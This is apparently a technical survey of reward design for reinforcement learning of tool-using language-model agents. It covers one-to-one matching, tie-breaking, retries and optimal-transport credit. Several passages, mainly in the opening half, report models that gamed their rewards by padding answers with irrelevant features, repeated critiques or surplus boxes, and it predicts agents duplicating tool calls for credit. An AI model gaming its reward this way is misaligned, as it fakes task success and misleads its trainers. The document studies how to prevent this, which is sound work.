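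The standard errors measure variation between test decisions, not between training runs, and the recall-only reward had only one run in this set-up. One more run, in a second implementation with different software and hardware, supports the result. In that run, the recall-only model scored 0.675, 0.122 ± 0.026 below the exact-reward model, and cited 7.03 features, 2.85 more than the exact-reward model. Both differences met the criteria that Arunkumar and colleagues had written down before the run, which were a loss of more than 0.05 and more than one additional feature.

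The model padded with additional items, not duplicates. The program treats the cited features as a set, so naming the user's role twice counts the same as naming it once, and the model could raise its recall only by naming more of the ten features. The experiment is good evidence that a reward without a precision term encourages surplus items, but it doesn't test whether a model would repeat the same item for credit.

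The reward also had a ceiling, unlike a summed similarity reward. In 75 of the 150 steps of the first recall-only run, all eight explanations earned the same reward and the model learned nothing. Once every explanation in a group covers a full reason, more padding brings no advantage.

Explanations in this run shrank from about 70 words to 60 while citing more features. In the other two papers, the padded outputs grew longer, so a designer who watched only output length would have noticed those exploits but missed this one.

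A related reward, which scores an explanation by how far the cited features settle the decision and also has no penalty for irrelevant ones, produced the same behaviour in two runs. The models ended at 0.667 and 0.639 on the exact reward, and the number of features they cited rose to 7.5 and 8.6. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested one of these models on real access policies, it still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. Its F1 of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. F1 does not penalise a model much for citing every possible item when a large share of them is relevant.

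A check before training gave a warning here, unlike the test with 49 critiques. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote artificial explanations of known quality, including some that cited every feature, and counted how often a reward scored the worse of two explanations higher. The recall-only reward did so in 19% of pairs. The artificial explanations included the kind of padding that the model later learned, which may be why this check worked and the other didn't.

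This result is relevant to the best-score rule for the trip example, because that rule is also a recall measure. Repeating a call earns no extra credit under the rule, but extra calls aren't penalized, so an agent can still gain by trying many different ones. For example, an agent unsure of the travel date could search for flights on every day in May. One search would have the right date and score 1.0, bringing the total with the hotel booking to 1.75, compared with 1.55 for a single flight search with the wrong date.

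### Seen in training or predicted from a formula

All of the cases above happened in training, but they differ in whether a copy of an earlier action earned anything.

| Case | What the model did | Did a copy earn reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Hit reappearing targets | Yes, the full score each time |
| *VLM-R1* | Listed surplus and identical boxes | No, but copies could be free |
| Critiques scored by recall | Wrote too many critiques | Not known |
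| Critiques scored by F1 | Repeated identical critiques | Probably, through scoring errors |
| Explanations scored by recall | Cited irrelevant features | No |

The boat race and the repeated critiques come closest to one-to-many credit. The repetition is clear in the boat race, but that task has no reference answer. The critique task has one, but the repetition there probably depended on mistakes by the scorer. A summed similarity reward, by contrast, gives credit for copies even when every score is correct.

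None of these models was trained on a plain sum of similarity scores for tool calls. The warning by Qu and colleagues about repeated calls and the example of nine flight searches that earn 7.2 are predictions from the formula. *VLM-R1* explains reward hacking with a similar prediction, that an agent may do best by walking in circles forever in a maze that gives 1 point per step and 100 for leaving. The same reasoning applies to rewards that add up scores for single reasoning steps or trivial facts.

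The observed cases make these predictions more credible, because models padded their answers even where a copy was merely unpenalized or where the reward soon reached its maximum. They don't show how quickly a tool-using agent would begin to copy its calls, or whether a reward for the final answer would limit the copying. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It reports that the tests for some tasks in AppWorld, an agent benchmark built on simulated everyday apps, accept a duplicated action. Agents had repeated such an action in 29 archived runs, all of which failed, but Abrich did not train a model to test whether it would learn to do so.

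## How does one-to-one matching stop duplicate credit?

One-to-one matching pairs each target with at most one call, and only paired calls earn their similarity scores. In the trip example, the flight search (call A) and the hotel booking (call B) still earn 1.55 together. Five copies of call A earn 0.8 instead of 4.0, because only one of them can be paired with the flight target.

### Choosing the pairs

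Finding the best set of pairs is known as the assignment problem. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if call i is paired with target j and 0 if it is not. The best matching maximises the total similarity

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every call i and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every target j.

The choice is easy in the original example because each call resembles only one target. It becomes harder if the reference also contains a return flight, so that the traveller wants to fly from London to Rome on 6 May and back on 13 May. Call P searches for flights from London to Rome on 13 May, so its route matches the outbound flight but its date matches the return. Call Q searches for flights on the same route on 5 May. Call B books the hotel, as before.

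| | Outbound flight | Return flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call P | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Call Q | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Call B | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

A simple program might go through the calls in order and give each one its best remaining target. Call P would take the outbound flight and call Q would be left with the return flight, for a total of 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.95. Swapping the two flights gives 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 2.15.

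With three calls and three targets, a program could check all six complete pairings. With 11 of each, there are almost 40 million, and some of Qu and colleagues' test tasks need 11 calls. Qu and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, to find the best matching without trying every possibility.

The algorithm works with losses instead of scores. It first replaces each score with the amount by which it falls short of the best score in its row:

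| | Outbound flight | Return flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call P | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Call Q | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Call B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

A zero marks a call's favourite target, and here calls P and Q have the same favourite. The algorithm next subtracts the smallest number in each column from the whole column. This changes only the column for the return flight, where the smallest number is 0.2:

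| | Outbound flight | Return flight | Hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call P | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Call Q | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Call B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |

We can now pick three zeros, one in each row and column. They pair call P with the return flight, call Q with the outbound flight and call B with the hotel, which is the matching worth 2.15.

Subtracting a number from a whole row or column doesn't change how complete pairings rank. Each complete pairing uses exactly one entry from every row and column, so the subtraction lowers all their total losses by the same amount. No entry is negative at the end, so a complete pairing made entirely of zeros has the lowest possible total loss.

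If the zeros don't yet allow a complete pairing, the algorithm covers all of them with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. It then subtracts the smallest uncovered number from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry where two lines cross, and checks again for a complete pairing. If there are more calls than targets, the program adds dummy targets that score 0 against every call, and a call paired with a dummy counts as unmatched.

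### Why a copy adds nothing

Suppose an agent makes a call c that has a positive score against only one target, g, and then makes an exact copy, c′. A one-to-one matching can pair g with c or c′, but not both. If it pairs g with c′, then c adds nothing to the total, so replacing c′ with c gives the same total without the copy. The agent therefore can't reach any total with the copy that it couldn't reach without it.

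For the same reason, altered copies add no credit as long as they score no higher than the original against g and 0 against everything else. Searches for flights on 3, 4 and 5 May score 0.8 each but earn only 0.8 together. Unlike a filter for similar calls, matching still rewards a useful correction. A search with the right date scores 1.0 and replaces call A as the match for g, which raises the total, including the hotel booking, from 1.55 to 1.75.

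Qu and colleagues give an example of such a replacement. The agent first searches for a castle "overlooking" a "valley", but the reference call specifies one "on the hill" in "Yosemite Valley". One of the search's three values is correct, so it scores 0.6 under their formula. After another tool identifies the valley, the agent searches again with the right values. The second search earns 1.0 and the first earns 0.

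A duplicate call can still earn credit if the reference contains several calls to the same tool. A perfect search for the outbound flight scores 1.0 against the outbound target. It also scores 0.4 against the return target, because the tool and parameter names match. Making that search twice therefore earns 1.4, although the agent never looked for a return flight. A third identical search adds nothing, and a real search for the return flight would have earned 1.0 instead of 0.4. Identical calls can earn credit at most once for each target they resemble, and the total can never exceed the number of targets.

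### What unmatched calls cost

Matched rewards produce very different advantages for the four-attempt GRPO group from the trip example. When the reward summed raw scores, the two complete attempts each had an advantage of −0.35, and the attempt with five copies had +1.68. The table shows the new totals and advantages, first with no penalty and then with a penalty of 0.2 for each unmatched call.

| Attempt | Total, no penalty | Advantage | Total, penalty 0.2 | Advantage |
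|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.55 | +1 | 1.55 | +0.90 |
| A and B | 1.55 | +1 | 1.55 | +0.90 |
| A only | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.27 |
| A five times | 0.8 | −1 | 0 | −1.52 |

Matching alone makes the complete attempts more likely and the copying attempt less likely. The turn-by-turn advantage that Qu and colleagues add shifts in the same direction. From turn 2 onwards, the complete attempts earn 0.75 and the other two earn 0, so the hotel booking gets an advantage of +1 and the second copy of the flight search gets −1.

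Without a penalty, duplicate calls don't change the reward. An agent that makes both calls and then repeats call A three times still earns 1.55. If GRPO uses only the total reward for each attempt, this attempt receives the same advantage as one without duplicates, and training reinforces the duplicates along with the useful calls.

The discounting in the turn-by-turn advantage discourages some of this padding. Suppose three attempts book the hotel at turn 2, while a fourth repeats the flight search at turn 2 and books the hotel at turn 3. With γ = 0.9, the fourth attempt's reward from turn 2 onwards is 0.675 instead of 0.75. The gap is small, but dividing by the standard deviation turns it into an advantage of −1.73 for the repeated search.

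A penalty for unmatched calls can lower the total with each extra copy. In the formula Qu and colleagues use, a matched call earns its similarity score and an unmatched call earns −λ, where λ is a fixed penalty that may be zero. With λ = 0.2, five copies of call A earn 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0. This assumes that a pair with a score of 0 counts as unmatched. If one copy of the flight search were paired with the hotel target at a score of 0, it would escape the penalty and the total would be 0.2.

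The penalty also applies to honest mistakes. If the agent makes call A, corrects the date and books the hotel, it receives 1.75 for its matched calls, but the penalty for the unmatched first search subtracts 0.2. That leaves 1.55, the same as if the agent had left the wrong date alone. With a larger penalty, correcting the date would lower the reward from tool calls, and only the reward for the final answer could make the correction worthwhile. The agent also loses 0.2 when it repeats a search after a time-out.

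Designers of rewards for image tasks have handled surplus actions in other ways. *VisionReasoner* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) pairs predicted boxes with reference boxes and gives each sufficiently accurate pair a reward of 1 divided by the number of predicted or reference boxes, whichever is larger. If an image contains two dogs and the model boxes one of them correctly, this part of the reward is 1/2, and adding nine copies of that box lowers it to 1/10. *SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures the quality of a model's boxes by averaging over matched pairs only, so unmatched boxes don't affect this measure.

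### From object detection to reinforcement learning

Object detection used a similar rule long before designers applied one to tool-call rewards. PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition challenge that began in 2005, counted a second box on the same object as a false detection. DETR, a detection model from 2020, brought one-to-one matching into training. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair each object with one prediction and learns to classify the leftover predictions as "no object".

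DETR makes all its predictions at once. Models that list objects one after another usually learn by imitating reference lists, and they often list the same object repeatedly. *Falcon Perception-HD* (Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning with matched rewards to correct this repetition in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The model receives an image and a phrase, and for each object that fits the phrase it produces a centre, a size and a mask (the pixels the object covers).

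The original model relied on two clean-up steps. One deletes an object whose centre is too close to an earlier centre. The other, non-maximum suppression, deletes a mask that overlaps too much with another. Both steps need hand-tuned thresholds, and non-maximum suppression can delete a real object that stands partly behind another.

For reinforcement learning, Chaybouti and colleagues paired predictions with reference objects by the Hungarian algorithm and accepted pairs with an intersection over union above 0.5. The reward is

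reward = −(missed objects + 0.3 × surplus predictions)

Every near-duplicate counts as a surplus prediction, even if the model shifts it by a few pixels. In an image with ten objects, a complete list without duplicates earns a reward of 0, a complete list with three duplicates earns −0.9, and a list that misses one object but has no duplicates earns −1. Adding a doubtful prediction raises the expected reward if its chance of matching a missed object is above 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. A duplicate has almost no chance of matching one. Higher penalties for surplus predictions worked less well, and Chaybouti and colleagues chose the low penalty of 0.3 because the model tended to list too few objects in crowded scenes.

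The duplicate rate was the share of predicted masks that non-maximum suppression would delete. On SACO, a segmentation benchmark, it fell from 5.7% to 0.7% with the clean-up of centres switched on. It fell from 36.2% to 2.1% with the clean-up switched off, though the paper's text gives 39.2% instead of 36.2%.

The new training data could also have been the cause, because people had removed duplicates from part of it by hand. To test this, the researchers trained one version of the model to imitate the same data. The table shows results on PBench, another segmentation benchmark. Duplicates are measured without the clean-up of centres, and F1 scores are measured without either clean-up step. The last two columns are for images with very many objects.

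| Training | Duplicate masks | Masks per image | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.1% | 182 | 64.9 |
| Imitation of the new data | 46.4% | 248 | 62.5 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 5.1% | 165 | 80.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.2% | 156 | 78.8 |

The new data alone cannot explain the improvement, because imitating it made duplicates more common. The model also did not simply learn to write shorter lists. In images with more than 300 objects, its F1 after the usual clean-up rose from 55.9 to 77.3, which would not have happened if it had left out many real objects.

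The result also held for a much smaller model of a different design, which Chaybouti and colleagues trained from scratch on public data. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning with the matched reward, its F1 on COCO without non-maximum suppression rose from 14.3 to 59.6. Applying non-maximum suppression added 10.9 points before this training but only 0.2 afterwards.

These experiments are good evidence that a matched reward can remove duplicates from a model that already produces them. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the duplicates came from imitation rather than from an exploitable reward. Chaybouti and colleagues also tried rewards that measure the accuracy of each match more finely, but did not report a run in which duplicates earned full credit.

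### Rewarding only forward progress

Unlike the order of objects in a list, the order of steps in a task often matters, so *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* uses sequential matching. The method samples eight attempts at a task and, if any succeed, takes the longest successful one as the reference. A separate language model with fixed weights then scores how closely each step of a failed attempt resembles each step of the reference.

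A step of a failed attempt earns credit only if its similarity to a reference step is at least 0.6 and that reference step comes after every reference step already credited. The credit is (similarity − 0.4) / 0.6, so a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.83. The method multiplies this credit by a weight of 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark, and adds the result to the step's reward.

Suppose an agent succeeds on one attempt by searching for flights, searching for hotels and booking a room. On a failed attempt, it searches for flights twice, searches for hotels and stops. The first flight search in the failed attempt earns credit for matching the first step of the successful one. The second flight search matches the same step and earns nothing. The hotel search earns credit because it matches a later step than any credited so far. If the agent had searched for hotels before flights, ordinary one-to-one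 matching could reward both searches, but the sequential rule would reward only one.

"Forward" refers to positions in the reference, not time. By default, the method processes a failed attempt's steps in an order based on their length, which the training software has already computed to balance its workload. A later copy can therefore receive the credit before an earlier one. The researchers argue that strict time order gives too much credit to routine opening moves, and success on ALFWorld, the simulated household, was 3.3 points lower with time order.

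They also tested the method without the forward-progress rule, so that a failed attempt could earn credit repeatedly for the same reference step. This is close to a direct comparison of one-to-many and single credit. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 93.7% of ALFWorld tasks with the rule and 90.1% without it, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 1.6 points over three runs each. The difference is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

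The effect also varied by task. Without the rule, success fell from 88.6% to 66.5% on tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp, and from 90.9% to 77.8% on tasks with two objects to put away. Success rose slightly on three of the six kinds of task. The researchers attribute the overall drop to rewards for repeated steps, but do not report how often the agents repeated steps.

Repeated credit could do only limited damage in this design because it affects comparisons between individual steps. A second advantage still compares whole attempts by their actual success, so a failed attempt cannot score higher there than a successful one, however many steps it repeats.

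### Training results for tool calls

The most relevant training results for tool-using agents come from the one-to-one version of *MatchTIR*. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 2,215 tasks from FTRL, a collection of simulated tool-use environments. They tested the models on separate FTRL tasks and on two other tool-use benchmarks, BFCL and ToolHop. In the main runs, they set the penalty for unmatched calls to 0. The table gives the average over the three benchmarks.

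| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.78 | 33.99 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 31.32 | 34.92 |
| *ToolRL* scoring over the whole attempt | 31.82 | 35.36 |
| *MatchTIR*, one-to-one matching | 36.07 | 39.92 |

One-to-one matching scored 4.75 points higher than GRPO with a final-answer reward on the smaller model and 5.00 points higher on the larger. Qu and colleagues report one score for each setting and don't give the spread between repeated runs, but the similar improvement in both models makes chance a less likely explanation.

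These gains do not measure how much reward hacking the matching prevented. Qu and colleagues would have needed to train another model on the raw summed scores to measure that, and they did not do so in any of their experiments, including those in the appendix. GRPO with a final-answer reward gives no credit for tool calls, so it offers no direct incentive to duplicate them. The improvement over it may therefore come entirely from more detailed feedback.

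In another experiment, on the FTRL tasks, the larger model scored 34.63 with a final-answer reward. Adding the matched rewards to the total for each attempt raised the score to 36.86, and adding the turn-by-turn advantage raised it to 39.28. About half of the improvement therefore came from how training assigned the rewards to turns.

The trained models also made fewer calls, and more of them succeeded.

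| Model | Tool calls | Successful calls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, untrained | 1,444 | 15.4% |
| 4 billion parameters, *MatchTIR* | 1,297 | 27.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, untrained | 1,593 | 19.1% |
| 8 billion parameters, *MatchTIR* | 1,373 | 27.9% |

Qu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to avoid excessive or redundant calls. Failed calls also fell, from about 1,221 to 936 for the smaller model and from about 1,289 to 990 for the larger. But these comparisons are with the untrained models, so any training that improved tool use might have had the same effect. A count of calls also doesn't show how many were duplicates. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the trained models padded their attempts with many extra calls.

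*HIDIFFTIR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same matching, again with no penalty for unmatched calls, but gives more weight to targets that few attempts in the group get right. Its models scored 39.48 and 40.25 on the FTRL tasks, compared with 35.43 and 39.28 for *MatchTIR*. The *MatchTIR* scores in this comparison are identical to the published ones, so the results are evidence that others can build on one-to-one matching, but not an independent replication of the original results.

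Qu and colleagues also tested penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for unmatched calls. As the penalty rose, the agents made fewer wasted calls but also solved fewer sub-questions. Precision (the number of sub-questions solved divided by the number of tool calls) increased by less than one point from 36.33, while recall (the share of sub-questions solved) fell from 44.18.

This trade-off is unsurprising, since about 72% of the models' calls still failed after training and the agent's instructions were to correct a failed call and keep going until it had an answer. Each new attempt leaves another call unmatched, so a penalty large enough to deter copying also discourages these retries.

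## Does one-to-one matching credit the right action?

One-to-one matching limits the reward an attempt can earn, but it doesn't always determine which call earns it. Suppose an agent searches for flights in turn 1 (call A), books the hotel in turn 2 (call B) and repeats call A word for word in turn 3. The algorithm can pair the flight target with either copy of call A. Both matchings total 1.55, so neither is preferred.

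The choice matters once training assigns rewards to turns. Qu and colleagues discount later rewards by 0.9 per turn. Leaving out the rewards for the hotel and the final answer, the two matchings give these returns:

| Copy that earns the 0.8 | Return from turn 1 | Return from turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Turn 3 | 0.648 | 0.8 |

This difference can reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose three other attempts search for flights in turn 1, compare hotel prices in turn 2 (which matches no target) and book the hotel in turn 3. All four attempts total 1.55, so comparing whole attempts gives no signal. From turn 3 onwards, the other three receive 0.75 each. If the first copy of call A receives the credit, the repeated search has an advantage of −1.73 and each hotel booking has +0.58. If the second copy receives it, the repeated search has +1.73 and each hotel booking has −0.58.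 In the second case, training would discourage three useful bookings because of how a tie was broken in a different attempt.

Which copy deserves the credit depends on what the tool returned. The copy in turn 3 was useless if the search in turn 1 found flights, but useful if that first search timed out. The similarity score is the same in both cases. Different calls can also tie, since searches for two different wrong dates each score 0.8.

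### How often ties change the credit

*Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) looked for such ties in attempts by the released 4-billion-parameter *MatchTIR* model. The researchers chose 200 of the model's training tasks, half of them with references that use the same tool more than once, and ran the model four times on each. For each attempt, a program listed every set of rewards that the calls could receive from equally good matchings. They counted an attempt as affected if it contained at least two different calls and at least one call's reward could vary by 0.10 or more.

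Of the 800 attempts, 495 made several calls, and 93 of these were affected (18.8%, 95% confidence interval 14.1% to 24.0%). The affected attempts belonged to 20 groups of four, and in 14 of those groups the choice of matching could reverse the sign of an advantage. In a second audit with 200 other tasks and new random seeds, there were reversals in 14 of 22 affected groups.

Identical calls contributed to most of these cases, but 29 of the 93 affected attempts contained none. The researchers deliberately chose many tasks with repeated tools, so the 18.8% isn't an estimate for tool use in general.

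The released code also favours earlier calls when scores are equal. The *MatchTIR* paper describes the Hungarian algorithm, but the code sorts all pairs by score, keeping tied pairs in call order, and accepts each pair whose call and target are both still free. *PACT* (2026), which builds on *MatchTIR*, uses the same kind of greedy matching. Greedy matching can miss the highest total score, as it would in the earlier return-flight example, but the released code always found it in the first audit.

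To measure the preference, Zhang and colleagues compared each call's reward with its average over all the equally good sets of rewards. Calls in the first half of an affected attempt gained 0.196 more than calls in the second half, and 0.174 more in the second audit. Giving the code the same calls in reverse order left the totals unchanged but reversed the sign of an advantage in 13 of the 20 groups, and in 14 of the 22 in the second audit.

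These reversals may not have affected the published models. The turn-by-turn credit depends on a setting that is off by default, and the public quick-start script does not visibly turn it on. When Zhang and colleagues reconstructed what the script does, they found reversals in 6 of 20 groups. They found reversals in 1 of 9 groups when they considered ties only in attempts without identical calls, and in none of 7 groups when they also excluded attempts with tool errors. They do not know which setting Qu and colleagues used for training.

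The second audit also failed two of the six criteria that the researchers had set in advance, so its official verdict was "Weak". One criterion covered ties that reverse an advantage in a different attempt, as with the hotel bookings above. It required both the positive and the negative advantage to be at least 0.05 away from zero in 60% of these cases, but only 5 of the 11 cases (45%) met that threshold. The other criterion required a score of 0.70 for predicting which groups were at risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The actual score was 0.589.

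Nobody has trained models with different tie-breaking rules to see whether the choice affects their performance. The closest evidence concerns single training updates. In the same 11 cases, changing the matching changed the direction of the update to one small set of parameters by a median of 11 degrees, and always by less than 45. The researchers designed a further analysis of 15 tasks after seeing the earlier results. In 14 of those tasks, the released code's update was also a step in the right direction under every other equally good matching. Ties can give individual turns the wrong credit, but there is no evidence that they make the trained agent worse.

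### What each way of handling ties costs

A designer can break ties with a fixed rule, such as crediting the earliest of the tied calls. This makes the rewards reproducible and works well for duplicates, because the later copy gets no credit. But when a search times out and a retry works, the rule credits the search that timed out. Crediting the earliest successful call would handle both cases, and the matching would still have the highest possible total. The reward program would then need the tools' responses as well as the text of the calls.

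Choosing at random removes the preference for early calls but adds noise. In the affected groups of the first audit, a random choice among the equally good sets of rewards would change the sign of about 20% of the nonzero advantages, compared with a fixed choice. Averaging over the possibilities avoids this noise, but the designer has to decide whether to average the rewards or the advantages. In the trip example, averaging the rewards gives each copy of call A 0.4, which is less than the 0.75 for a hotel booking, so the repeated search has an advantage of −1.73. Averaging the two possible advantages, +1.73 and −1.73, gives 0 instead. Zhang and colleagues found that this decision changed the sign of at least one advantage in 7 of 20 groups in the first audit and 8 of 22 in the second.

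The most cautious option is to use an advantage only if it has the same sign under every equally good matching. In the affected groups, this rule kept 76.0% of the nonzero advantages in the first audit and 70.4% in the second. The rest provide no training signal, even when they belong to useful calls. In the trip example, the rule would discard the advantages of the three hotel bookings and the repeated search.

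Checking every matching can also be slow. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so the effect of a tie in one attempt depends on how the program resolves ties in the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can check all the combinations in the worst case. The groups in their audit were small enough to check in full.

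### Valid plans that the reference leaves out

Even without ties, matching gives the wrong credit if the reference omits a valid way to do the task. Suppose the reference uses one company's flight search and the agent uses another's. The similarity formula gives the agent's call a score of 0 because the tool names differ, even if both searches return the same flights.

Equivalent tools are common in large collections. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, examined 7,360 requests, each with one approved combination of tools. Their method, ToolEx, uses language models to split each request into steps, look for other tools that could do each step and check whether the resulting combinations would work. It found at least one alternative tool for 67.9% of the steps and an average of 5.3 valid combinations per request.

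The researchers then scored eight systems that search for tools to fit a request, giving each system its best score against any valid combination. This raised scores by an average of 6.5 points on a common measure of ranking quality. It also reduced the lead of a 4-billion-parameter system trained for this task over its untrained counterpart from 7.2 points to 3.8. Part of the original lead came from learning which of several equivalent tools the benchmark listed. A reward based on a single reference could teach an agent to do the same, although Zhu and colleagues studied tool search, not reinforcement learning.

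Adding references can fix this error if the reward program matches an attempt against each complete reference and keeps the highest total. The program should not combine the best-scoring targets from different references, because their steps may not work together. For example, a login token from one booking site is useless on another, and ToolEx rejects such combinations. The added references may still contain mistakes, since ToolEx uses language models to judge whether tools are equivalent and does not run them. However, in a test on 568 tasks, agents given the alternative tools succeeded more often than agents given the original ones, by 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points depending on the category, which shows that many of the alternatives work in practice.

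Another option is to reward calls that run successfully and lead to the right answer, without comparing them to a reference. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) give each attempt up to 10 points and scale the total to between 0 and 1. An attempt earns 1 point for a valid format, up to 3 for correct tool names, parameter names and data types, 1 if every call runs successfully, and 5 for a correct final answer. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward and with several others. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved, by number of steps required.

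| Reward used in training | 1 step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and final answer | 94.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *ToolRL*, with a reference | 90.0 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *TIER* without the point for successful calls | 95.2 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
| *TIER* | 99.4 | 97.9 | 100 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the poor results of *ToolRL* to its penalty for valid alternatives, which become more common in longer tasks. Their own results cast doubt on this explanation. Like the full version of *TIER*, the version without the point for successful calls uses no reference, yet it did almost exactly as badly as *ToolRL*. Rewarding calls that ran successfully seems to have mattered more than avoiding a reference.

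*TIER* also gives up the protection against repetition. Extra copies of a call don't reduce the reward as long as they run, because an attempt that gets everything right earns the full reward however many calls it makes. *EnvFactory* (2026) instead compares the calls with a reference, checks the database's final state and penalizes long sequences of calls. The database check would accept a hotel booking made by an unexpected route, but it can't verify a flight search, which changes nothing in the database. Calls that only read information therefore still need the comparison with the reference.

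### Retries and necessary repetition

If a flight search times out and the agent retries it, the released *MatchTIR* code credits the search that failed. The retry still receives some credit through the discounted rewards of later turns, but none for obtaining the flights. Better references can't fix this, because they are written in advance and only the tools' responses show which calls timed out.

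Even those responses may not show whether a retry is justified. *RetryBench* (2026) notes that a timed-out call may have failed before it ran, may still be running, or may have finished without the agent seeing the result. Retrying completes the task in the first case and creates a duplicate in the other two. Retrying a hotel booking is safe if the booking system accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets it recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

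*RetryBench* therefore checks whether the information available to the agent supported its decision, separately from whether the decision turned out well. A reward based only on the outcome would reinforce a reckless second booking whenever the first happened to have failed. Counting only duplicates, on the other hand, gives a perfect score to an agent that never retries.

Rewarding only the final answer does not solve the problem either, because a retry that worked is still penalized if the final answer is wrong. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), all four models tested on a set of mathematics problems retried more often in runs that ended with a wrong answer, so attempts to recover often received negative credit.

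The researchers' remedy raises the advantages of tool calls whenever their average within a group is negative. Together with two other changes to training, it improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by 4.61 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points for a 3-billion-parameter model. The gains don't show how much the treatment of retries contributed.

Some tasks need the same call twice even when nothing fails. If the traveller wants to know whether the fare has changed since the hotel booking, the agent has to repeat its flight search. The second search earns no reward if the reference lists the search only once. Listing every repetition in the reference fully fixes this error when the number of repetitions is known. It is less useful when an agent has to keep checking whether a hotel has confirmed a booking, because the right number of checks varies.

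Repeated targets cause a different problem for scores that depend on order. In M3-Bench, a benchmark for tool use, Zhang and colleagues found that identical calls at different steps left such a score undetermined for 14 of 213 references. Comparing one of these references with itself produced 32 equally good matchings. Every call earned full credit under all 32, but a score for correct call order ranged from 0 to 1 across them.

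### Research without a reference trace

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to "deep research" tasks, in which an agent explores a broad question over many searches. Adding a few more references would still leave out most reasonable sequences of searches.

One alternative is to compare attempts with each other. *Self-Credit* (2026) identifies each search by the documents it returned and matches searches from different attempts if their documents overlap enough, so two searches with different wording can count as the same action. Matching is easiest when all attempts use the same document identifiers. It is harder in the open-web tasks that *Self-Credit* also covers, where links and page positions have different labels in each attempt. A match also doesn't show whether the evidence both searches found was useful.

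*TRACE* (2026) measures usefulness more directly for questions with a known answer. After each tool call, a model with fixed weights estimates how likely the correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The call's credit is the change in a score based on this likelihood. A search that finds decisive evidence earns large credit, and an exact repetition should earn little because it adds no information. The method doesn't need a reference sequence, but it needs a correct answer, which a request for a broad research report usually doesn't have.

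## What happens when one target's credit is shared among actions?

A reward can divide the credit for one target among several calls, whose combined credit can't exceed the target's total. The second version of Qu and colleagues' method does this with optimal transport.

### Piles, holes and plans

Optimal transport finds the way to move material from one set of places to another with the least effort. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) explains it with piles of dirt and holes. Each action is a pile and each target is a hole. The piles contain exactly enough dirt to fill the holes, and the mover has to use all of it. The mover can split a pile among several holes and fill a hole from several piles.

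For tool calls, the dirt is an abstract weight that adds up to 1 on each side. If an agent makes m calls and the reference has n targets, equal weights give each call 1/m and each target 1/n. A transport plan is a table whose entry Zᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from call i to target j. No entry may be negative, and the rows and columns must have the right sums:

Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ = 1/m for every call i

Σᵢ Zᵢⱼ = 1/n for every target j

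Moving weight has a cost that depends on where it comes from and where it goes. Qu and colleagues use the negative of the similarity score, so the cheapest plan is the one with the highest total similarity. Each call earns the scores in its row of the similarity matrix, multiplied by the weights it sends:

rᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ Sᵢⱼ

In the trip example, suppose the agent makes the flight search (call A) and the hotel booking (call B). Each call and each target weighs 1/2. The best plan sends all of call A's weight to the flight target and all of call B's to the hotel target, for a total of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.775. If the agent makes only call A, that call weighs 1, but the flight target has room for only half of it. The other half has to go to the hotel target, where it scores 0, so the total is 0.4. If the agent makes call A five times, each copy weighs 0.2, but the flight target still has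 room for only half of their combined weight, so the total is again 0.4.

The total is a weighted average of similarity scores, so it can't exceed 1 however many calls the agent makes. In the earlier GRPO group of four attempts, the two complete attempts now get a reward of 0.775 and the other two get 0.4. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as under one-to-one matching without a penalty.

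Programs usually add a smoothing term to the problem and minimise

Σᵢⱼ Zᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − εH(Z)

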